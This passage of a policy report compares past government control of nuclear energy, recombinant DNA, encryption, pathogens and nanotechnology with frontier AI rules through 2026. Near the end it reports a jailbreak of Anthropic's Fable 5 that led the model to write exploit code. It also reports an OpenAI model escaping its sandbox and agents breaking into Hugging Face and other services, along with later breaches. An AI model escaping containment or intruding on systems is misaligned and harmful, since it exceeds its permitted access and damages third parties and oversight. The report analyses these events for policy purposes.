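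The US Department of Commerce still argued in 2001 that export controls could be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, who may have been the intelligence services' main worry, could get it anyway. The policy also did lasting damage, because standards written in those years permitted deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023.

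### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded the next year with a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and the rules took effect in April 1997, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. The CDC, the federal public health agency, listed 38 microorganisms and toxins, and laboratories that sent or received them had to register and report each transfer. The rules did not cover a laboratory that already had anthrax and kept it.

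In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax, some of them to congressional offices. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The Patriot Act, which Congress was already preparing after the attacks of 11 September, became law that October. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a legitimate purpose and barred some people, such as those with certain criminal records, from possessing listed pathogens at all.

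The President signed a broader law on bioterrorism on 12 June 2002, six months after its introduction, according to the law review note *Responding to Bioterrorism*. Anyone who held a listed human pathogen had to notify the government by 10 September, according to the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program*. Full rules on possession, use and transfer took effect on 7 February 2003. In 2012 the government shortened the list and imposed stricter security on the most dangerous agents.

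The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters. If so, the attacker had legitimate access, and a register of laboratories would not have kept anthrax from him. A national AI project would face a similar problem, since state ownership doesn't make every employee trustworthy.

### How long the responses took

| | Trigger | First state action | First binding rule | How far control held |
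|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Report of fission, January 1939 | Advisory committee, October 1939 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946: seven and a half years | Complete at home until 1954, but the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949 |
| Recombinant DNA | Open letter, July 1974 | NIH advisory committee, October 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976, for grant holders only: 23 months | Scientists complied; the NIH loosened the rules from 1978; no federal statute |
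| Strong encryption | Public-key cryptography, mid-1970s | NSA pressure on researchers, late 1970s | Export controls already existed: no lag | About two decades, with leaks; mostly gone by 2000 |
| Dangerous pathogens | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | Patriot Act, October 2001 | Patriot Act: weeks. Law of June 2002: eight months. Its full rules: 16 months | Still in force |

The lags depend heavily on when one starts counting. The Atomic Energy Act came seven and a half years after the discovery of fission but only twelve months after Hiroshima. The lag for recombinant DNA was five years if one counts from Pollack's telephone call rather than Berg's 1974 letter.

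Congress took between a few weeks and a year to pass a law after people had died. That is faster than the two years assumed for a new statute in the worked example on takeoff. But the window in that example, with capability doubling every 89 days, was just under nine months. The pathogen law of 2002 would have passed just in time, but its full rules would have come about seven months too late.

Both laws also built on existing controls. In 1946 Congress gave the Commission a monopoly that the army already held, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points out. In 2002 Congress extended a programme that already had a list of pathogens, registered laboratories and an agency in charge. A country with no AI inspectorate, no register of chips and no list of dangerous systems would probably take longer. That supports setting these up before an emergency, even if the first versions are as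 limited as the 1997 rules on transfers.

An early start does not guarantee that a state will keep control of a technology. The state had legal powers over encryption before the technology left government laboratories, but still lost control of it.

### What made the difference, and where AI stands

Four circumstances differed between the cases and may help explain the results.

| | Nuclear energy, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Encryption, 1990s | Pathogens, 2002 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
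|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War or disaster first | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not on that scale |
| Key material scarce and visible | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Chips yes, trained models no |
| Private firms already profiting | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| State the main funder | Yes | Yes | No longer | Partly | No |

New statutes seem to have depended mostly on a disaster. Congress passed one after Hiroshima and another after the anthrax letters, while the bills on recombinant DNA failed as fear faded. The number of deaths was not decisive. The anthrax letters killed five people, but they reached the offices of the legislators who wrote the law.

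Frontier AI has had alarming incidents, such as the hacking by AI agents in 2026, but none has frightened the public as those attacks did. Vermeer doubts that AI ever will, because pictures of bombed cities and nuclear tests gave people a fear of nuclear technology that AI may never arouse. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people associate AI with harmless chatbots, but treats this as a problem of understanding that a government could overcome. The recombinant DNA case partly supports that view, since a few worried experts were enough to stop the experiments. But they had to persuade only a small profession and an agency that could cut off its funding.

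Whether controls lasted seems to have depended most on the material each technology required. Bomb fuel comes from large plants that are hard to hide, so the Commission could own all of them. Pathogens are also physical, but a vial is small and the pathogens in it can multiply. Encryption had no material to seize, and anyone with a copy of the code could make another.

AI resembles both extremes. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialized chips in buildings that inspectors can find, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of policies that depend on stopping the distribution of software or weights, and thinks that hardware controls may also fail if ordinary computers become powerful enough. This suggests that a state has its best chance of control before or during training, and a much smaller chance after somebody has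 published the weights.

Controls on AI model weights may face a slightly easier constitutional problem than controls on encryption did. The judges who sided with Bernstein reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. Nobody can read weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than like speech. No American court has settled the question for frontier models.

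The commercial interests in AI most resemble those in encryption. Congress took control of the nuclear industry in 1946, when it barely existed, and Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit recombinant DNA, was founded only in the year the NIH issued its guidelines. But by the late 1990s, American software companies could show that customers were turning to foreign suppliers not bound by US export controls, and that argument led the government to lift most of the controls. AI companies are far more important to the economy than software exporters were then, and they can make the same argument about Chinese competitors. The argument should be less convincing for advanced chips, which few companies can make, than for models that anyone can download.

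Because the NIH distributed state funding, it could make rules in under two years without Congress and enforce them by withholding grants. Private companies and investors fund most frontier AI, so threatening to withhold grants would have little effect. A government could attach safety conditions to its own contracts, and companies that badly wanted its business would accept them, but others could turn the contracts down.

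Private funding also makes another Asilomar less likely. During the 1974 moratorium, Berg's colleagues gave up experiments for several months, but the head of an AI company who paused alone might lose the company's lead and have to answer to its investors. Vermeer thinks the moratorium worked because a small group of researchers shared values and agreed on a narrow, technical risk. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, even many of its signatories ignored it.

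### What four cases leave out

These four cases are too few to separate the causes. Four yes-or-no circumstances can combine in sixteen ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. In 1946, for example, the state was the main funder, the material was scarce, no industry objected and a war had just ended. Any one of these might have been enough for a monopoly, or all four might have been necessary. The cases also all come from one country, and although their variety helps with comparison, it makes them unsuitable for estimating how often states succeed.

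A list of controlled technologies also leaves out those that nobody tried to control, such as the Internet, so anyone relying on it will tend to overestimate how often states step in. The American government paid for the Internet's early development and then deliberately left its design and standards to private organizations. Vermeer says the risks to safety and national security were largely unforeseen at the start. He uses the Internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they can see what harm it does, it is hard to change.

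*Can a technology really be stopped?* cites drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing as proof that governments can hold back an industry, and argues that they often do so too much. The examples show that states can restrain companies, but they are weaker evidence that states can stop a dangerous technology, because a few unlicensed hairdressers do little harm and housing rules don't need to work in every country at once.

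Finally, none of the four technologies could improve itself. Bacteria evolve, but they don't deliberately redesign themselves. Plutonium itself became no harder to control during the year Congress spent arguing over the Atomic Energy Act. Encryption kept improving only because people worked on it, and officials who revised their limit every year or two still couldn't keep up. Keeping up would have been even harder if each new cipher had helped design the next.

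## What happened with nanotechnology

Nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, strong encryption and anthrax all existed by the time the American government made rules for them. Molecular nanotechnology still doesn't exist, although people have warned about it since the 1980s and have been drafting rules for it almost as long. Its history shows how states respond to a danger that exists only in designs and calculations.

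### From grey goo to cheap weapons

In 1989 David Forrest wrote *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* for a course on law and technology policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper discussed the self-copying assemblers that Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation*. Forrest imagined people making a trillion trillion assemblers and then reprogramming them to make other things quickly and cheaply. If the number of assemblers doubled every hour, a single one could multiply to that many in a little over three days.

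In a "grey goo" accident, escaped assemblers turn everything alive into more assemblers. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that they could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week. But Freitas also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to fight them. Such a machine would also be very hard to design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which pointed out that a single tiny machine would have to move about, protect itself with a shell, carry and read its own blueprints, digest whatever it landed on, and build copies from the result.

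In 2004 Drexler published a paper conceding that large-scale molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). He now preferred factories in which tiny machines fixed in place would make parts and larger machines would assemble them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, wrote that a machine removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

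That made the accident less likely but did nothing about weapons. The institute expected military uses to include advanced aircraft and precision munitions at low cost. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) thought the main risk was what the factories would make, not the factories themselves. A factory could also make the parts for another factory. If each factory produced another every week, the owner of the first would have about a thousand after ten weeks, and a rival that started a few months late might never catch up.

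### Rules for a machine that nobody had built

Forrest wanted a new federal agency, with rules in force before anyone built the first assembler. He took the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on chemicals, as his model. Developers would have to notify the agency before they made any device that could replicate in nature or change its surroundings significantly by itself. The controls would tighten at the most dangerous time and then relax:

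| Stage | What exists | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assembler yet | Experts write safety standards; the agency is ready before the breakthrough |
| 2 | Assemblers, but no safe place to test them | Inspectors work at the main sites, under heavy security, and the agency reviews every product |
| 3 | Sealed laboratories that let only information in or out | Anyone may experiment inside them; guarded factories make the approved products |
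| 4 | An "active shield" that destroys hostile machines | Most controls end |

He rejected a ban because small laboratories could hide the work, and because a ban would have to cover a large part of ordinary science. He also considered lawsuits inadequate for ensuring safety, because a runaway assembler might destroy the biosphere, killing everyone who could sue and causing more damage than any developer could pay for.

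Forrest's controls, like Hibbard's for AI, only had to last until something better replaced them. The weak point is the replacement, a shield against attacks. Forrest expected attacks to unfold in minutes or seconds, so the shield would have to work automatically all over the world, and whoever designed it would have enormous power.

Forrest wrote that informed estimates for the first assembler ranged from 2000 to 2030, and wanted most of the framework ready within ten years. No government adopted the framework. In a later post, *Disparate paces of law and technology*, Forrest thought it likely that nothing like it would exist before assemblers did.

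Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wanted to stop earlier, relinquishing the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that society should rely on ethical guidelines and oversight. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy's call for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). But Hughes judged in 2007 that Joy's proposal had had little effect on policy.

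Drexler and eleven others had drafted the Foresight Guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. According to Jacobstein, they were still debating whether to publish them widely when Joy's article appeared. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the release of the first public version two months later, in June 2000. Joy suggested one of the additions, a link to developers' insurance.

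Under the Foresight Institute's guidelines, developers should build replicators that cannot copy themselves in nature. A device might depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, or on instructions broadcast from outside. It might also have an expiry date and leave a record of every copy.

The rule on encrypted blueprints is meant to prevent replicators from evolving. When a bacterium copies its genes with one mistake, the result usually still works and occasionally works better. A replicator with a mistake in its encrypted plans can't build anything, so it leaves no slightly altered descendants for natural selection to work on. The rule protects against accidents by people who follow it, but a terrorist could leave the encryption out.

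The guidelines were voluntary. The 2004 version turned them into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each point. Jacobstein hoped that the guidelines would eventually become the basis for enforceable law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. He admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made organizations reluctant to accept the guidelines.

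### Reynolds's three options

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, attended the Monterey workshop and sat on Foresight's board, so his approval of the guidelines isn't independent evidence for them. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) compared prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation combined with civilian research.

His first argument against prohibition was that the technology was hard to define. A ban on assemblers alone would leave researchers free to do nearly all the preparatory work, while a broader ban would cover much of chip-making and biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, since researchers needed only computers and microscopes that they often built themselves. Officials would have to approve related research in advance, which would slow honest scientists but hardly affect those working in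 secret. Finally, he argued that a ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of the research might do as much harm as the technology itself, because a few rogue states would have a monopoly and nobody else would know how to defend against them.

This last argument assumes that a few hidden laboratories would succeed in a reasonable time. That is doubtful, because thousands of open laboratories with billions of dollars have not built an assembler since 2003. Even a ban that some laboratories evaded would probably have delayed an assembler considerably, though a broad ban would also have stopped useful research.

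Reynolds thought a military monopoly might work for a while. The government could classify the research, hire the best people and make private work difficult, as it did with nuclear energy after 1946. But he gave examples of how awkward this became. A small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its invention contained a nuclear secret, so its own staff needed security clearance to keep working with it. In 1953 a former bomb scientist asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to hold some calculations he had done on his own. He had no clearance and couldn't get it, so he had broken the law by doing them.

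Reynolds expected more trouble of this kind with nanotechnology, because the knowledge was more widespread and the experiments were cheaper. He quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, who imagined "five smart guys from Somalia" gaining a permanent advantage while American rules held back American companies. Reynolds also feared that secret projects would contain more undetected faults, and that Pentagon officials might end up deciding who got a cure for cancer.

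He preferred the approach that had worked for recombinant DNA, which combined containment rules for research with heavy reliance on professional norms. The government might also license people who worked with general-purpose replicators and control some exports. He warned that very strict rules are often self-defeating. For instance, the American workplace-safety agency had regulated only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces, because the law demanded such severe limits that each new rule was a huge burden.

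Reynolds also expected Congress to act quickly and badly after a scare. In 1995 a *Time* cover story about pornography on the internet, based on a study that critics later discredited, helped produce the Communications Decency Act. He hoped that guidelines prepared in advance would limit the damage when a scare about nanotechnology came.

Professional norms, his preferred option, work best on people who don't intend harm. He partly acknowledged this weakness when he wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse rather than accident. The rules on recombinant DNA are also a weak precedent, since hardly anyone was trying to misuse that technology.

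### Hughes's case for global enforcement

Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed that relinquishment would fail. He argued that states would not give up technologies that could cure diseases or clean up industry, and that they would need the research to defend themselves against anyone who cheated. But he also thought self-regulation by scientists or individual countries was inadequate. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories everywhere, backed by sanctions and, if necessary, military force.

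He proposed using satellites to detect the heat of replicators in the wild, an idea he took from Freitas. Manufacturers would fit DNA-printing machines with electronic locators, sell them only to approved laboratories and program them to refuse dangerous sequences. Reviewers would check some research before publication. Even Kurzweil and Joy agreed on something similar to this review in 2005, when they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genetic sequence.

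The arms-control record that Hughes cited gives little reason for optimism. Neither the United States nor Russia agreed to let inspectors visit nuclear sites whenever and wherever they chose. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan to add some, partly to protect biotechnology companies' secrets. (Hughes incorrectly writes that the United States left the convention.) Hughes admitted that inspections were becoming less useful as laboratories shrank, and that his proposal might sound as quixotic as Joy's.

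Reynolds's objection about perfection applies to this regime too, because the one small laboratory that inspectors miss may be the only one that matters. Hughes's partial answer was to spend public money on defences, since he didn't expect companies to invest in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse.

The two men disagreed most about timing. Reynolds wanted regulation to grow step by step from experience, while Hughes wrote of global controls, "We must create this regime before the threats emerge." If replicators could spread within days, experience would come too late, and Hughes would be right about when to start. But his regime would have required enormous spending and loss of privacy to guard against a machine that still doesn't exist almost twenty years later.

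### What governments did

When Reynolds's article appeared, a bill authorizing nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research was awaiting President Bush's signature. He signed it in December 2003. The American programme has spent more than $40 billion since 2001, very little of it on assemblers. Researchers looking for grants had stretched the word "nanotechnology" to cover chip-making and new materials, and most of the money went to those fields.

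The act gave some attention to the speculative dangers. It required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The council also had to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In 2006 it replied that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and advised the government to fund experiments. In Britain, a 2004 report commissioned by the government from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future.

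Regulators concentrated on nanomaterials, which were already on sale. Jacobstein explained that very small particles can get into the lungs, through the skin and perhaps into the brain, and may behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. *Overseeing the Unseeable* (Davies and Rejeski, 2007) called nanotechnology a perfect test case for the future of environmental protection.

In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to submit safety data voluntarily, and only about thirty did. In 2017 it made reporting compulsory under US chemicals law. Manufacturers must disclose the identity, quantity, uses and known hazards of certain nanoscale substances, generally 135 days before they start making a new one. The EU went further by amending the annexes to REACH, its main chemicals law. Since January 2020, companies that register a substance have had to describe its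 nanoscale forms and supply safety data for them, and they may not sell the substance without registering it.

Neither set of rules is about machines that copy themselves, and no binding rule in the United States or the EU appears to address assemblers specifically. Some general laws would still apply. For example, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* considers it unlikely that the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a medical device that could replicate or mutate inside a patient. But Jacobstein mentions an analysis by Reynolds's students that found existing arms-control treaties might not apply to weapons based on molecular nanotechnology.

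Predictions about nanotechnology regulation differed widely. Foresight Institute's *The government is coming* reports a talk in which Nancy White of Central Michigan University expected federal limits on self-replication, probably based on Foresight's policies. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Regulation?* quotes a 2001 news article in which the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle said lawmakers were unlikely to act soon, because they understood so little and the major consequences were one to three decades away. Merkle has been right so far. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that governments everywhere will regulate replicators very tightly, but nobody can test that until someone builds one.

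### Where the technology stands

Some scientists doubted from the start that assemblers could work. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the molecular machines in living cells already build complicated products. Cells show that molecular machinery is possible, but not that anyone can build a general-purpose version out of diamond.

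By 2026, physicists could place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers, but the method is far too slow for manufacturing. Protein engineering, which Forrest had mentioned as one way to build an assembler, has come further, and work on computational protein design was recognized with a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a programmable machine that can build arbitrary products atom by atom, let alone one that can copy itself.

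Yudkowsky worried that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, which now looks unlikely. But progress in protein design came largely from AI, and AI that did most scientific research might considerably shorten the remaining work on nanotechnology. In that case, states would have to deal with assemblers during an AI takeoff, with no agency, treaty or legal definition covering them.

### Two readings of the record

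Governments funded nanotechnology and regulated the products that existed, but made no rules for molecular assemblers. They may ignore speculative dangers in general, or they may have examined this one, judged it remote and sensibly waited. In either case there would be no rules as long as nobody builds an assembler, so the lack of rules doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The official studies are some evidence that governments chose to wait. But a government that had chosen to wait would probably have decided what it was waiting for, such as the first machine to build a copy of itself from simple parts, and put somebody in charge of watching for it. No government seems to have done this.

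A rough calculation suggests that a study without a trigger is only weak evidence that a government was careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of careful governments would commission a study and 50 per cent would set a trigger, compared with 30 per cent and 5 per cent of careless ones. If the two decisions are independent, a careful government is about 1.4 times as likely as a careless one to commission a study without setting a trigger, since (0.8 / 0.3) × (0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 1.4.

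The record also bears on the national-security argument that states take control of technologies that could decide a war. Forrest expected enormous pressure to develop assemblers for that reason, and Jeremiah thought their military uses could change the balance of power more radically than nuclear weapons had. Yet no government is known to have started a Manhattan Project for them. The most likely reason is that most officials did not believe such weapons were possible, so they saw no need to race for them or restrain them.

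Internal papers from around 2003 might help separate the two explanations by showing whether officials weighed the danger or never discussed it. The response to a laboratory demonstration of a machine that could partly copy itself would also help. A government that had been waiting for evidence should start work on rules within months, while one that ignores speculative dangers would do nothing until somebody was hurt. The American agency took nine years to move from its voluntary scheme to its compulsory one, which suggests that even a government that notices a problem may be slow, though the agency had little reason to hurry over nanomaterials.

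The best test would be a technology that arrived after experts had described its dangers. Frontier AI can provide that test, but assemblers can't yet because no one has built them.

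## What governments have done about frontier AI up to December 2026

By 2026 the European Union, China, the US federal government and some American states had written rules for frontier AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and everyone else also lost access for 18 days. In July AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and the US government responded mainly with voluntary agreements and committees.

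### Laws that apply when a model is released

The EU's AI Act gives officials the widest powers. Since August 2025, companies have had to test models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

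On the five-step scale, the Act combines a duty to disclose with part of a licence. Officials can inspect a model and take it off the market, but a company doesn't need their approval before releasing it. The Act's threshold is also milder than Hibbard's, since crossing it gives the company extra duties but doesn't make the model illegal.

China has had something closer to a licensing system since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

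California's SB 53, a disclosure law in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as events involving death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an AI broke into a company's computers but hurt nobody, the incident might not count. New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

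Most of these rules begin to apply when a company offers a model to customers. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to assess risks during training too. China's rules exempt systems that the public can't use. California goes a little further by making large developers report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Product-safety law usually works this way, which makes sense for most products because they can't harm the public before they leave the factory. But an AI can reach the outside world from inside a laboratory, and the first AI able to speed up AI research dramatically would probably work there for months before anyone could buy it.

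### Federal policy up to June 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both AI safety and American competitiveness (AGORA policy database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). Its disclosure requirement lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI (text in Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A president can create controls quickly by executive order, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly.

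Controls on chips have lasted longer. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the broader AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the list of controlled goods. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Trump's officials rescinded the rule that May, saying it stifled American innovation. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

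Chip licences are legally binding controls, step three on the scale, but they restrain only foreign developers. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model it likes on them. In the same month as the Nvidia decision, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government was therefore using its legal powers partly to prevent controls on American companies.

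The next federal measure was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It was a reduced version of one he had declined to sign in May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then uses this test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

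A test of ability should stay useful longer than a threshold based on computing operations, because more efficient algorithms can't help a dangerous model fall below it. The order resembles the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in this respect. But the test covers only hacking, and developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

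### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later the government imposed a mandatory licence on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for a small group of partners working on computer defence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again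 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government caused the suspension, although Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also advised clients to look for indirect uses, since a sales program or coding tool might pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone noticing.

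The two sides disagree about what set off the order. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that this amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's reply that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later reported that all eight models it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

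Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best argument for the order. If officials think foreigners may be about to get a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. If the order was a mistake, it kept a product that had been on sale for three days off the market for 18 days. But if officials applied the same standard to every model that somebody had tricked in a small way, hardly any could stay on the market. Anthropic doubts that anyone can yet make a model that resists all such tricks.

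### Whether the order was legal

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company, without public notice or a waiting period, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

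According to the Harvard Law Review, this letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation fits badly because the order covered every foreigner, not just those users. The statute fits better, but it leaves open whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

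American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This applies, for example, when a foreign engineer reads controlled source code in California. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its code or weights. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

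The government could reply that a model's answers can give the technology away, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But a rival can also, with a lot of effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggested that the government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, such as instructions for building cyberattack tools, but the letter named the models and not particular answers.

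Congress seems to have had doubts too. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model's output was protected information. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the case. The next company to receive such a letter won't know whether it has to obey, although few would risk disobeying.

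### What the suspension says about speed

The letter arrived three days after the models went on sale, faster than the one week that the worked example on takeoff allowed for an order under existing legal powers. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but did not review this order, which partly explains the speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need those departments' formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

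This is the best evidence so far that a government could act even within a short window. It weakens the claim that states are always too slow, but the speed depended on three favourable conditions. The department already had a legal tool, though a doubtful one. A trusted company had brought the problem to the government, so officials didn't have to discover it. And the models ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people worldwide would have had copies by the 12th, and a letter to Anthropic would have achieved very little.

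The order also restricted only the use of the models, so Anthropic's American staff could keep training better ones. It may have made the models less safe for a while because, as Rozenshtein points out, it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An AI that might escape human control would have stayed in the laboratory, with fewer people watching it.

The order also affected the wider voluntary system. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious ways around the safeguards quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for government research. When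 a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Access under the June order is still formally voluntary, but a company that refuses it now has reason to expect similar restrictions.

Control of this kind is easy to abuse. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to blacklist it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The order may not have been a punishment, but that is hard to show when the government acts through a secret letter and publishes no standard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic wants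 the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and open process.

### The July intrusion

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.

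*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, used exposed logins to get into at least four online services and targeted a customer of another AI company. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported another case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

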